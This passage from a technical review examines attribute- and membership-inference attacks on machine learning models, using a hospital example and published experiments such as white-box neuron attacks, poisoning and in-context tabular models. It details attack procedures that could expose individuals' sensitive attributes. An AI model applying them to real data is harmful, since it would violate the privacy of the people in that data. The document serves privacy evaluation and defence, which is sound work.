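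The test counts how often the synthetic records win but not by how much, so a tiny advantage on every attribute would also produce 100%. A better predictor might predict more accurately from the real records and reverse some of the results. Simulant's low scores don't show that it is safe, because the test would miss a leak that affected only a few patients.

### An experiment for a particular model

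A developer can answer the question for a given model by varying the attacker's access and the choice of targets separately. The hospital from the earlier example would first set aside some patients at random and train its model on the others. It would then build two attackers with the same auxiliary data, known attributes and true labels. One imputes ethnicity from these alone, and the other also receives the API's confidence scores for every possible ethnicity. Both attackers try to identify Hispanic patients among those used for training and among those set aside.

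Suppose the precision among each attacker's most confident guesses is as follows:

| Attacker has | Patients left out of training | Patients in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary data | 60% | 60% |
| Auxiliary data and API | 64% | 75% |

The API adds four points for patients the model has never seen, so the attacker learns something about the population from it. It adds 15 points for patients in the training data, and the extra 11 come from their own records leaking. The hospital could reduce those 11 points by training the model in a way that prevents memorization, but this might do little about the other four.

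Giving both attackers the true label matters, as the income rule on Adult shows. With only 100 names per list, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four points, so the hospital would also have to repeat the experiment with new random splits until it had enough guesses to tell a leak from chance. Separate results for each large group of patients would show whether a small overall difference hides a large one for a minority, as it did in the census.

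The hospital still has to decide how good to assume the attacker's auxiliary data is. If it tests only with records that match its own patients, the API may seem to add nothing, even though it would greatly help an outsider with a few dozen records from a different region. So the hospital would have to run the experiment with several auxiliary data sets, ranging from a close match to almost no data.

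## How success changes when the attacker knows little

In an experiment on Texas-100X and Census19, Jayaraman and Evans gave attackers auxiliary data sets of different sizes and origins. An attacker with few records knows little about patterns in the population, such as how ethnicity relates to age and diagnosis. Attackers can also know little about the target, perhaps only a patient's age and sex. A model trained on data from the population can supply some of the missing knowledge about it, but missing facts about the target are harder to replace.

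### Smaller and skewed samples

The well-informed attacker had 5,000 records from the same population as the training data. Other attackers had only 500 or 50, and some had records from an unrepresentative part of the population. In the hospital data, the unrepresentative records came either from the seven hospitals with the most patients, where 30% of patients were Hispanic, or from the 266 with the fewest, where 19% were, compared with 28% overall. In the census data, they came from either the 58 most populous or the 210 least populous areas, where about 4% of people were Asian, compared with 6% overall. Each attacker picked the 100 people it judged most likely to have the sensitive attribute from 10,000 candidates.

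Jayaraman and Evans combined imputation with the API in two ways. One attack multiplies the imputation probability by the model's confidence, as WCAI does. The other trains a decision tree on the auxiliary records, for which the attacker already knows who is Hispanic. The attacker computes the imputation probability for each record and gets the model's confidence from the API, and the tree can learn which pairs of values indicate that a person is Hispanic. Multiplication always gives a higher score when the model is more confident, whereas the tree can also learn that low confidence is the better sign.

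They also designed a white-box attack, which uses the neurons of the target network. A neuron is a small unit that combines its inputs into a single number, its activation, and this network has 512 of them in its hidden layers. The attack has five steps:

1. Set the ethnicity in every auxiliary record to "Hispanic", whatever it really is.
2. Run the records through the model and note each neuron's activation.
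3. Calculate how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with whether the patient really is Hispanic.
4. Keep the ten neurons with the highest correlations.
5. Score each target by the average activation of these ten, giving more weight to those with higher correlations.

The best neuron had a correlation of 0.39, and the top ten each averaged above 0.27. Because every record now has the same ethnicity filled in, a neuron's output can differ between patients only because of their other attributes. The attack is therefore also a form of imputation, but it uses patterns that the model learned from 50,000 training records. The attacker needs their own sample only to identify which neurons are useful.

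The next table shows the precision of each attack on Hispanic patients. Bold figures beat imputation by more than the error margins.

| Attacker's records | Imputation | API, multiplied | API, tree | Neurons alone | Neurons, multiplied | Neurons, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, all hospitals | 62% | 58% | 60% | 49% | 59% | 64% |
| 500, all hospitals | 39% | **47%** | 42% | **52%** | **62%** | 51% |
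| 50, all hospitals | 24% | **35%** | **33%** | **47%** | **42%** | **50%** |
| 5,000, largest hospitals | 63% | 60% | 60% | 49% | 58% | 59% |
| 500, largest hospitals | 39% | 42% | 39% | 50% | **51%** | **54%** |
| 50, largest hospitals | 40% | 43% | 43% | 45% | 48% | **50%** |
| 5,000, smallest hospitals | 44% | 49% | **48%** | **49%** | **52%** | **50%** |
| 500, smallest hospitals | 41% | 36% | 39% | 49% | 49% | 47% |
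| 50, smallest hospitals | 37% | 34% | 38% | **52%** | **54%** | 48% |

The model's confidence alone doesn't depend on the attacker's records, so its precision was 28% for every sample.

With records from all hospitals, the model helped more when the attacker knew less. The tree that used the API was two percentage points less precise than imputation with 5,000 records, but three points more precise with 500 and nine points more precise with 50. The tree that used neurons was more precise than imputation by 2, 12 and 26 points, respectively. But as the number of records fell from 5,000 to 50, precision fell from 60% to 33% with the API and from 64% to 50% with the neurons.

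The nine-point gain also overstates how much the API helps the attacker, because it is measured against imputation from 50 records, which did worse than picking patients at random. Any attacker can pick at random, and the tree beat that by only five points.

Having few records affected the white-box attack much less. Its precision without imputation stayed between 45% and 52% for every sample. With 500 records, multiplying its score by the imputation probability gave a precision of 62%, as good as imputation from 5,000 records. Access to the weights therefore let the attacker reach this precision with about 4,500 fewer patient records, but a hospital that offers only an API does not give that access.

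### Which gains exceed the error margins?

Jayaraman and Evans ran each attack five times and reported the average and standard deviation. They count a gain over imputation as significant if the attack's average minus its standard deviation is higher than imputation's average plus imputation's standard deviation. In their published figures, 8 of the 36 results that combine the API with imputation pass this test, four on each data set. Of the 54 white-box results, 30 pass, including 27 of the 36 for attackers with 500 or 50 records.

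The test is strict because an average over five runs is more stable than any single run. The three-point gain with 500 hospital records fails the test but may still be real. But with this many comparisons, some small gains could pass by luck.

The API results also lack a control, such as a decision tree trained without the model's confidence. When imputation ranks people badly, a tree might improve the ranking using only the imputation probabilities. The control would show how much of the gain comes from the API.

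### Imputation that gets worse with more data

The census results look even more favorable to the model:

| Attacker's records | Imputation | API, multiplied | API, tree | Neurons alone | Neurons, multiplied | Neurons, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, all areas | 91% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 88% | 87% |
| 500, all areas | 25% | 24% | 27% | **82%** | **80%** | **85%** |
| 50, all areas | 55% | 50% | 60% | 67% | **71%** | **73%** |
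| 5,000, most populous areas | 89% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| 500, most populous areas | 11% | 11% | **28%** | **82%** | **77%** | **83%** |
| 50, most populous areas | 36% | 25% | **55%** | **64%** | **65%** | **70%** |
| 5,000, least populous areas | 90% | 88% | 84% | 86% | 87% | 82% |
| 500, least populous areas | 46% | 45% | **56%** | **85%** | **84%** | **84%** |
| 50, least populous areas | 42% | 34% | **63%** | **65%** | **74%** | **78%** |

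When the records came from all areas, imputation had a precision of 55% with 50 records but only 25% with 500. More data from the same population can't make race harder to predict, so the drop probably comes from the neural network used for imputation. A sample of 500 contains only about 30 Asian people, and such a network can easily learn the wrong pattern from so few.

This weak baseline exaggerates the model's contribution. For the attacker with 500 records, the neurons appear to add 60 points over imputation from all 500, but only 30 over imputation from 50 of them. Common sense might do better than either baseline. Census19 includes each person's native country, and someone who named 100 people born in China, Vietnam or the Philippines would probably be right about most of them without any auxiliary data or model.

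Jayaraman and Evans removed race from the hospital records, so those records contain no such obvious clue. This makes the hospital results better evidence of how much a model helps an attacker who knows little.

### When the records come from the wrong place

Skewed samples reduced the attacker's success less than small ones did. With 5,000 records, an attacker who had data only from the largest hospitals imputed as well as one with data from all of them, and the census results barely changed. Imputation success fell sharply, from 62% to 44%, only when all the attacker's data came from the smallest hospitals.

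The more likely explanations for this are that ethnicity relates to the other attributes differently in small hospitals, or that the sample contained too few Hispanic patients to learn from. The lower share of Hispanic patients in those hospitals does not explain it by itself, because correcting the base rate would multiply everyone's odds by the same number and leave the ranking, and so the list of 100 names, unchanged.

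This was the only 5,000-record sample with which the model improved on imputation by more than the error margins. Access to the API raised precision from 44% to 48%, and access to the neurons raised it to as much as 52%. Kabir and colleagues obtained a similar result on Adult when the auxiliary data had misleading correlations within occupations. A model can help even an attacker with plenty of data if the data don't represent the people being targeted.

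### Patients whom imputation misses

Jayaraman and Evans used the well-informed attacker to look for patients who had at most a 30% chance of being Hispanic according to imputation, but a white-box score above 0.9. They found about 76 in each run, of whom 39 were Hispanic. In the census data they found about four such people, three of them Asian.

An attacker using only imputation would have missed these 39 patients, although the white-box attacker cannot tell which of the 76 are Hispanic. The comparison also favors the model, which was trained on ten times as many records as the imputation network. When Jayaraman and Evans trained the imputation network on 50,000 records, its highest probability rose from about 0.6 to 1, so it might have found some of these patients too.

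### An attacker with no records at all

LOMIA, the label-only attack, requires the attributes and true labels of many people in the training data. Dibbo and colleagues removed that requirement. In their attack, the attacker knows only the possible values of each attribute and sees only the model's predicted labels.

The attacker starts by making up a person with random attributes. They submit this record once with each sensitive value and keep it only if every version gets a different label. They then change some of the attributes at random and try again, making smaller changes after a long run of failures. The attacker uses the kept records and their predicted labels to train a classifier that predicts the sensitive value from the label and the other attributes.

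The method can't work if the sensitive attribute has more values than the model has labels, because at least two values would always get the same label. The "least information" in the paper's title refers only to building the classifier. To use it on a real person, the attacker still needs that person's other attributes and true label.

Dibbo and colleagues tested the attack on three decision trees. One predicts how people in a long-running US survey of young adults rate their lives, and the attacker tries to infer whether they have used marijuana. The other two are the steak tree and the Adult tree.

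| Target | Attack | Queries | Precision | True-positive rate | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used marijuana (19% yes) | Older black-box attack | 10,192 | 36.5% | 10.5% | 0.11 |
| | LOMIA | 10,192 | 24.9% | 44.3% | 0.11 |
| | Made-up records | 10,192 | 24.8% | 53.7% | 0.13 |
| | Made-up records, half the queries | 5,096 | 23.9% | 45.4% | 0.10 |
| Drinks alcohol (80% yes) | Older black-box attack | 662 | 80.4% | 100% | 0 |
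| | LOMIA | 662 | 84.3% | 74.4% | 0.15 |
| | Made-up records | 662 | 77.5% | 73.7% | −0.13 |
| | Made-up records, half the queries | 331 | 80.9% | 52.6% | 0.01 |
| Married (48%) | Older black-box attack | 70,444 | 88.1% | 22.4% | 0.30 |
| | LOMIA | 70,444 | 86.4% | 44.8% | 0.44 |
| | Made-up records | 70,444 | 86.2% | 44.8% | 0.44 |
| | Made-up records, half the queries | 35,222 | 86.2% | 44.8% | 0.44 |

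On Adult, the attack based on made-up records did exactly as well as assuming that every high earner was married. The attacker started with no census records, so this is a clear example of an attacker learning about a population from a model, even if most people could have guessed the rule.

The attack did poorly on the steak tree, which had probably memorized many individual answers. Made-up records are unlikely to match real ones, so querying the tree with them may not reveal much of what it memorized. Dibbo and colleagues point out that, averaged over three types of model trained on this survey, the version with half the queries had a precision of 81%, compared with 56% for LOMIA. But 80% of the respondents drink alcohol, so picking respondents at random and labeling them drinkers would have been about as precise.

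The marijuana results were only slightly better than chance. With the full number of queries, the attack named 2,082 people as users and was right about 516, compared with about 393 if it had picked them at random. The older attack, which uses base rates, named only 277 people but was right about 101 of them. An attacker who wants a short list of likely users would prefer the older attack.

### When facts about the target are missing

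Mehnaz and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker doesn't know all of a target's other attributes. LOMIA needs no extra queries in this case. Its classifier is a set of decision trees, and when a tree reaches a split on a missing attribute, it stops and returns the most likely prediction at that point.

Mehnaz and colleagues removed up to nine attributes from the Adult records, including sex, race, occupation and education, and LOMIA did about as well without them. They conclude that such attacks are more practical than earlier work suggested. But the attacker still had the target's income and had built the classifier from other people's more complete records.

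Income made up 90.4% of the classifier's measured importance when the target was a decision tree and 100% when it was a neural network. The attack barely used the nine attributes, so losing them could hardly reduce its accuracy. Without income, the classifier would have given everyone the same answer when attacking the neural network, and its accuracy would have been at most 52% instead of 70%.

CSMIA, the confidence-score attack, handles missing attributes by trying every value they could have. It counts how often each sensitive value leads the model to predict the true label and chooses the value with the higher count. If the counts are equal, it compares the total confidence scores. This takes many more queries:

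| Missing from the Adult records | Queries per person |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Sex | 4 |
| Occupation | 28 |
| Capital gain | 240 |
| Occupation and capital gain | 3,360 |

The last row would require 118 million queries for the full training set, and Mehnaz and colleagues stopped at two missing attributes. An attacker interested in one person might well be able to make the 3,360 queries needed. CSMIA's results hardly changed, even though the missing attributes, occupation and capital gain, made up 37.8% of the attributes' importance in the target model. But CSMIA predicted that nearly every high earner was married, so it too would have made little use of the missing attributes.

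The steak survey is a better test because its label is only weakly related to the sensitive attribute. CSMIA inferred the right age group for 156 of 331 people when the attacker knew their drinking habits, and for 148 when the attacker had to infer both age and drinking. LOMIA's correct inferences of age fell from 133 to 126. The number of people for whom only one age group led the model to predict the right steak preference fell from 75 to 62, and LOMIA's accuracy on them fell from 96% to 89%. These losses are small, but the test removed only one attribute from what the attacker knew.

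### Filling the gaps requires knowledge of the population

CSMIA treats every possible value of a missing attribute as equally likely. Suppose the attacker doesn't know whether the former hospital patient was an emergency or a planned admission, and the model gives these confidence scores for her true operation:

| | Emergency | Planned | Simple total | Average if 90% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
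| Hispanic | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.61 |

If the model predicts the right operation in all four cases, CSMIA compares the totals and guesses "not Hispanic". An attacker who knows that 90% of similar patients are emergencies, whatever their ethnicity, would weight the scores accordingly and find that the evidence favors "Hispanic".

In general, if u is the missing attribute, the attacker should choose the t that maximizes

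Σ Pr(t, u | v) × Pr(y | v, t, u),

where the sum runs over all values of u. The model's confidence scores estimate the second factor. The first describes the population, and the attacker has to learn it from auxiliary data or approximate it with base rates. An attacker who knows little about the population is therefore also worse at coping with gaps in the target's record.

### Changing the model instead

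By tampering with the model, some attackers can infer a sensitive attribute without knowing the target's other attributes. *Model Inversion Attacks for Online Prediction Systems* (Hidano, Murakami and colleagues, 2018) describes such an attack on services that keep learning from new data. The attacker adds malicious records to the training data until the model allows this inference.

A simple formula shows why this could work. Suppose a service predicts a drug dose as 10 + 4 × (has the gene) + 0.2 × (age). A dose of 22 could be for a 60-year-old without the gene or a 40-year-old with it. If the attacker can reduce the weight on age to zero, the dose depends only on the gene, and anyone who sees a patient's new prediction can infer whether she has the gene.

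Hidano and colleagues report that their attack worked against linear regression models on two real data sets. But it replaces one demanding requirement with another, since the attacker must influence the training data. The hospital in the running example trains its model once on its own discharge records, so an outside user cannot do this.

### Membership with half a record

An attacker can sometimes learn a sensitive fact just by finding out that someone is in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with diabetes, everyone in the data has diabetes. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a membership attack for an attacker who knows only part of a record.

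The attacker has white-box access to the model and a sample of complete records from the same population. The attacker sets the missing attributes to zero, then adjusts them to minimize the model's error on a known label. The completed record should look fairly typical of its class if the known attributes come from a training record, and more unusual otherwise. The attacker measures how unusual it is and compares this with the result from a second model, which the attacker trained on similar data.

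On three image data sets and one table of simulated physics data, the attack began to work when the attacker knew about half of the attributes. With 40% of the attributes missing, the AUC was around 0.6 on two of the data sets (random guessing scores 0.5). The attack generally improved when the attacker knew more attributes, and when the known attributes were the ones that mattered most to the model.

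The researchers then simulated the diabetes case. The attacker knew only three of the ten attributes (race, age and gender), and the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on how the attacker measured unusual records. Wang and colleagues write that such an attacker could reasonably conclude that a resident called Alice very likely has diabetes.

That conclusion is too strong. On the physics data, with 80% of the attributes known, one version of the attack correctly identified 24% of members but also flagged 10% of non-members. If a tenth of the residents were in the training data, only about 21% of the people flagged at those rates would be members. The attack also tests only whether a combination of attributes occurs in the data. Several residents may share Alice's race, age and gender, so even a correct match might be for one of them instead of her.

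### Why the true label is so hard to do without

The attackers in these experiments lacked different things, but most of them had the true label or something close to it:

| Attack | What the attacker can lack | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| LOMIA with gaps | up to nine of the target's attributes | the target's true label, and other people's records and labels |
| CSMIA with gaps | one or two of the target's attributes | the target's true label and remaining attributes |
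| Dibbo and colleagues | any real records to learn from | the target's true label and other attributes |
| Hidano and colleagues | all the target's non-sensitive attributes | the target's prediction, and influence over the training data |
| Wang and colleagues | about half of the target's attributes | a valid label, the model's weights and a sample of complete records |
| Jayaraman and Evans's neuron attack | the target's true label | the target's other attributes, the model's weights and a sample of complete records |

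The label matters because attacks such as CSMIA ask which sensitive value best explains it. An attacker who doesn't know the label would have to consider every label the target might have. But the confidence scores for any version of the record add up to 100%:

Σ Pr(y | v, t) = 1 for every t,

where the sum runs over all labels. Once the attacker has added up the possibilities, "Hispanic" and "not Hispanic" explain them equally well, and only imputation remains. In the hospital example, an outsider who doesn't know which operation the woman had can't learn her ethnicity by comparing the API's scores in this way.

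The argument assumes that the scores reflect only how operations relate to patients' attributes. A model that has memorized its training records may be unusually confident when the attacker enters a patient's real ethnicity, whichever operation it predicts. An attacker who doesn't know the label could then choose the ethnicity that gives the highest score, but this would work only for patients whose records the model had memorized.

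## Does it matter whether the person was in the training data?

An attack that uses the true label can work on anyone from the same population, whether or not the model has memorized their record. Comparing its success on people inside and outside the training data shows how much being included adds to the risk.

### Attribute advantage

Yeom and colleagues define a measure for this comparison:

attribute advantage = success rate on members − success rate on non-members.

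If an attack is right about 70% of members and 68% of non-members, its attribute advantage is 0.02. The advantage is this small even if the majority guess is right for only 50% of people, because the attack beats that guess by almost as much for non-members as for members. Jayaraman and Evans found a similar risk for members and non-members in their imputation study, so by this measure there was little leakage.

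Yeom and colleagues also considered comparing the attack with the best possible guess from knowledge of the population. They decided against it because they feared it would count general trends the model had learned as leaks. The best possible guess would already account for every such trend, but nobody can compute it from real data, and a weaker substitute would make the model look leakier than it is. Comparing members with non-members avoids this problem because population patterns help the attack equally in both groups.

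An attacker can raise the measure by doing worse on non-members, for example by deliberately answering wrong whenever a person does not seem to be in the training data. Yeom and colleagues accept this loophole because such an attacker must be able to recognize members, which is itself a loss of privacy.

### Overfitting and influence

A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training records than on new ones, as Jayaraman and Evans's hospital network was. An attacker with a patient's complete record can exploit this gap by concluding that the patient was in the training data (a "member") whenever the model predicts the right procedure. Against that network, the test would flag 61% of members and 46% of non-members. Yeom and colleagues prove that the test's membership advantage, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, always equals the accuracy gap, which is 0.15 here.

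For attribute inference, it also matters how strongly the sensitive attribute influences the prediction. Yeom and colleagues worked this out for the warfarin attack. In the simplest case, the attribute has two equally common values and the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If changing the attribute shifts the predicted dose by τ, the attack is right with probability

Φ(τ / 2σ),

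where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Overfitting makes σ smaller for members than for non-members. The table shows the result if σ is 5 mg for members and 10 mg for non-members.

| Effect of the gene on the predicted dose | Success on members | Success on non-members | Attribute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 58% | 54% | 0.04 |
| 14 mg | 92% | 76% | 0.16 |
| 40 mg | almost 100% | 98% | 0.02 |

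The advantage is largest when the gene has a moderate effect. When the effect is small, the attack's accuracy is close to chance for everyone, and when the effect is large, the attack is right about nearly everyone. The patients in the last row are the most exposed, even though the advantage there is lower than in the first row.

Yeom and colleagues tested the warfarin attack on 4,819 patients, averaging the results over 100 random splits into training and test data. For both genes, the attribute advantage grew as the model overfitted more. The same attack failed on Netflix users. The model predicted a user's rating of one film from which of 17,769 other films the user had rated, and the attacker tried to infer whether the user had rated a particular one of those films. With so many inputs, a single film probably had too little influence on the prediction.

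Models can also leak membership without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues tampered with the training software for image classifiers so that a colluding attacker, who knew which inputs to send, could recognize training images. The membership advantage was at least 0.9, even for a model that was almost as accurate on new images as on its training images. The tampering lowered the models' accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points, so their owners might not have noticed.

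### Turning a membership test into an attribute attack

An attribute attack can serve as a membership test. The attacker takes a complete record, hides one attribute, runs the attack to guess it, and concludes that the person was in the training data if the guess is right. Yeom and colleagues prove that this test's membership advantage equals the attack's attribute advantage. Attribute inference in their sense is therefore at least as hard as membership inference, and a guarantee that limits membership advantage, such as differential privacy, also limits attribute advantage.

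A membership test can also be converted into an attribute inference attack by running it on every version of the record, one for each possible value of the unknown attribute. On the warfarin data, this attack had a higher attribute advantage than the direct attack. Jayaraman and Evans later compared this membership-based attack with imputation.

Part of that result may come from the loophole. The attack gives no answer when no version passes the membership test, which should happen more often with non-members. Each missing answer counts as a failure, which lowers the attack's success on non-members and raises its advantage.

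In an even simpler attack, the attacker picks one of two values at random and answers only if the completed record passes a membership test. Suppose the test flags 90% of members and 40% of non-members, but gives the same result for a person's record and a copy with the other value. The attacker will be right about 45% of members and 20% of non-members, for an attribute advantage of 0.25. But only half of the attacker's answers will be right, the same as for a coin flip, because the test provides information about who was in the data but none about the attribute.

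### Telling a record from a near copy

A membership test can reveal an attribute only if it distinguishes the true version of a record from the false ones. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) found that existing tests were very poor at this. In most membership experiments, the non-members differ from every member in many attributes, but an attacker who is missing one attribute has to compare records that differ only in that attribute.

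Zhao and colleagues define two new tasks:

- In *strong membership inference*, the experimenter flips a coin and shows the attacker either a training record or a plausible record within a small distance r of it. The attacker has to decide whether the record was in the training data.
- In *approximate attribute inference*, the attacker fills in the missing attributes and succeeds if the completed record is within a distance α of the true one. The advantage is again the success rate on members minus the success rate on non-members.

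For yes-or-no attributes, the distance is the number of attributes that differ.

They argue that attribute inference is impossible wherever strong membership inference is impossible. Their proof assumes that an attack does about as well on a near copy of a training record as on an ordinary non-member. The attacker who guesses at random is a counterexample, because the membership test in that example flags near copies as members much more often than it flags ordinary non-members. The argument is more convincing for attackers who try to answer correctly about everyone.

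The experiments used three datasets. Location contains the places that Foursquare users visited, as 467 yes-or-no attributes. Purchase shows which of 599 products each shopper bought, and the researchers divided the shoppers into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes. The third dataset contains small images, each reduced to 50 numbers.

Zhao and colleagues made near copies of training records by flipping randomly chosen attributes. A membership test based on the model's error reached an AUC of 0.7 on the Location dataset when ten attributes differed. When only one to three differed, the AUC was close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. They found similar results with four types of model, and training the attack on near copies did not help. They explain that a classifier gives almost the same output for a record and its closest neighbors.

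They then turned three membership tests into attribute attacks. For Location and Purchase, they hid the 15 attributes that were most informative about the label and tried all 32,768 combinations of values. The table shows the simplest attack, which chooses the combination that makes the model most confident, whatever label it predicts. The last three columns give the difference in success between members and non-members.

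| Data set | AUC of the membership test | All 15 attributes right | At least 8 of 15 right | One attribute missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, 30 classes | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Purchase, 2 classes | 0.52 | 0.000 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Purchase, 10 classes | 0.56 | 0.000 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Purchase, 20 classes | 0.58 | 0.000 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Purchase, 50 classes | 0.63 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
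| Purchase, 100 classes | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

None of the three attacks had an advantage above 0.007 when it had to get every attribute right. Zhao and colleagues conclude that inferring exact attributes from a classifier is infeasible, but that approximate inference works and improves as the model overfits. When they enlarged the training set for the 100-class version of Purchase from 20,000 to 200,000 records, one attack's advantage at approximate inference fell from 0.12 to 0.03.

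Neither of these tasks is much like inferring a single diagnosis. Getting all 15 attributes right is hard, because an attacker who was right about each one 80% of the time would manage it for only about 3.5% of people, if the errors were independent. Someone who flips a coin for each attribute would get at least 8 right half the time, so that task is easy.

The last column is closer to the hospital example, and its results are less reassuring. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, chance would rarely produce a difference above about 0.045, but three of the six are larger. The loophole doesn't explain them, because this attack always returns an answer. It selected the true version more often for members, so the models must have retained some information about individual attributes.

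"Infeasible" is therefore too strong, even for these models. But the effect is small, and the researchers made the attack easier by hiding the most informative attribute. The leak could be larger in data with fewer attributes. A census record has perhaps a dozen, so changing one alters the record much more than changing one of 599 products alters a purchase record.

Zhao and colleagues also explain why Yeom and colleagues had more success with warfarin. A dose is a number, which reveals more about the patient than a class label does.

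### When the attacker can add training records

The attackers described so far could only query the finished model. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who can also poison the training data by contributing a small number of records before training, but has no other influence on training. Such an attacker might participate in a project where several organizations pool their data.

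Poisoning works by making the model's behavior depend more on the target's own record. Adding copies of that record would not do this, because the model would then be confident about the target whether or not the original was in the data. In one membership experiment, adding eight poisoned images, 0.02% of the training set, raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

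Poisoning also improved attribute inference on Adult. The true-positive rate for gender was 30 times that of an earlier attack. For relationship status, it rose from 4% to 18% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If about half of the targets have that status, more than 99% of the positive guesses made with poisoning at this false-positive rate would be right. Plain imputation did better once the attacker accepted a false-positive rate above 5%, so poisoning is more useful for making a few reliable guesses than for guessing about many people.

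Tramèr and colleagues describe attribute inference as a game in which the model trains on one version of a record and the attacker has to say which. If the experimenter chose the version by flipping a coin, imputation would be useless, and the game would test only whether the attacker can tell near copies apart. But imputation worked well on Adult, so the people in that experiment evidently kept their real attributes, and patterns in the population may have contributed to the attack's success. Those patterns are unlikely to explain the whole gain from poisoning, because the added records make the target's own record more important.

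The researchers found that poisoning increased the risk most for people who had been safest without it. In ordinary attacks, people with unusual records are the most exposed, but poisoning made typical people about as vulnerable. Cryptography that hides each organization's data from the others does not prevent this, because the attacker can follow the protocol and still choose which records to contribute.

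### Peaks in household electricity use

The strongest evidence that an individual's attributes can leak comes from models that fill gaps in a series of measurements. In *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) trained such models on half-hourly electricity readings from London households. The attacker knows most of a household's readings for a month but is missing 12 hours. The attacker uses the model to fill the gap and looks for peaks in the result, which can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use.

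Households have regular habits, so any good model could predict some of the peaks. For each of three types of model, the researchers therefore trained a control model of the same design on other households and gave it the same task. The models trained on the targets' data located peaks with a precision of 75% to 80%, compared with 40% to 45% for the controls. They also found 87% to 92% of the real peaks, compared with 48% to 57% for the controls.

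These figures probably overstate the risk to a typical household, because Taleb and colleagues attacked only households that their membership test had already identified. The test picks out households whose readings the target model reconstructs better than a reference model does, so the selection favors the target model in the later comparison. In the researchers' more general evaluation of the same three model types, the average error was only 7% to 14% lower on training data than on new data. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with a near doubling of precision across all households.

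In a further experiment, the researchers ranked households by the membership signal in the part of the month that the attacker already knew. For the top quarter, precision on the missing part was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than for all households. A membership test can help an attacker choose whom to target, even if it can't identify the missing values.

This attack does not have to tell near copies apart, because the model itself produces the missing values. A peak also counts as correct if its timing is off by no more than an hour. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this is approximate attribute inference, but here an approximate answer can be enough to show that somebody was at home.

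### Models that keep records in their context

Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, make predictions from a hospital's records without training on them. These models, which include TabPFN and TabICL, first learn how to predict from examples by training on millions of simulated tables. The hospital then supplies its patients' records as examples, called the context, and asks for a prediction about a new patient. The model needs these records, or a representation of them, for every prediction. For these models, a person counts as a member if their record is in the context.

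In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) attacked recent versions of both models using a clinical data set on maternal health. The attacker could tell with nearly 100% accuracy whether the most vulnerable record was in the context. This worst-case result does not show how exposed a typical patient is.

Average results are available from Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, who tested TabPFN on five data sets:

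| What the attacker can do | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| See labels only | 0.55 |
| See confidence scores | 0.73 |
| See labels and add records to the context | 0.81 |
| See confidence scores and add records to the context | 0.96 |

With confidence scores alone, the AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 across the five data sets. On Adult, which is much larger than any of the five, it was 0.58.

These attacks compare predictions made with and without a person's record in the context. Their success does not show that an attacker could infer one of the person's attributes. Suppose the former hospital patient is in the context, and the attacker submits her record with the wrong ethnicity. Her real record would probably still be the most similar example, and it lists the same operation. The model might predict that operation almost as confidently as it would with the right ethnicity, so even a perfect membership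 test could reveal nothing about her ethnicity. In a table with few columns, though, one wrong attribute might noticeably change the prediction.

Fine-tuning such a model, which means continuing its training on real data, can also leave traces of records in its weights. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (Capano and Böhler, 2026) introduces a way to detect these traces. The method fills the context with copies of a single row, each with a different answer, so that the context doesn't favor any answer. If the model still favors the answer from its fine-tuning data, that preference must come from its weights. Capano and Böhler also shuffled the answers before training, to keep the model from inferring them from general patterns, and compared the results with those of the original model.

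Capano and Böhler used this method to test for membership and found signs of memorization in eight of ten tasks, with an AUC of up to 0.67. They had trained the model under artificial conditions, on a single task with the same examples repeated for many rounds. The signs largely disappeared when they trained it on several tasks together and varied the examples.

### A test with randomly assigned values

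A similar experiment could show whether any of these models reveals a person's sensitive attribute. The hospital would choose 1,000 patients and flip a coin for each one to decide whether to record her as Hispanic, regardless of her real ethnicity. It would then train a test model on the altered records, or place them in the context of a table model. The attacker would receive the patients' other attributes and their operations, and would try to infer whether the hospital had recorded each one as Hispanic.

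Imputation can't help, because the coin is unrelated to a patient's age, diagnosis or operation. An attacker who learns nothing from individual records should guess correctly for about half of the patients, and a score above about 53% would be unlikely to come from luck. A membership test that flags near copies as often as real records would also score 50%, even if it recognized members well.

Kabir and colleagues came close to this design in their experiment with balanced neighbors, where CSMIA and LOMIA were about as accurate as random guessing. But their sample of 100 people is too small to detect a leak of a few percentage points, and neither attack specifically tests for signs of membership.

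The coin will give some patients an ethnicity that fits poorly with the rest of their record, and models tend to memorize unusual records more than typical ones. The experiment could therefore overstate the risk to real patients. To check this, the hospital could look only at patients whose assigned ethnicity was correct, and compare the attacker's success on them with the attacker's success using a model trained without their records.

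The hospital should also examine the attacker's most confident guesses separately. If the model had memorized the ethnicity of 20 of the 1,000 patients, the attacker's overall score would rise only from 50% to 51%, even though those 20 patients were fully exposed.

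## What differential privacy and other defences prevent

Yeom and colleagues proved that differential privacy limits attribute inference, while Jayaraman and Evans found that it barely affected their attack. Both results hold because the two teams measured success differently.

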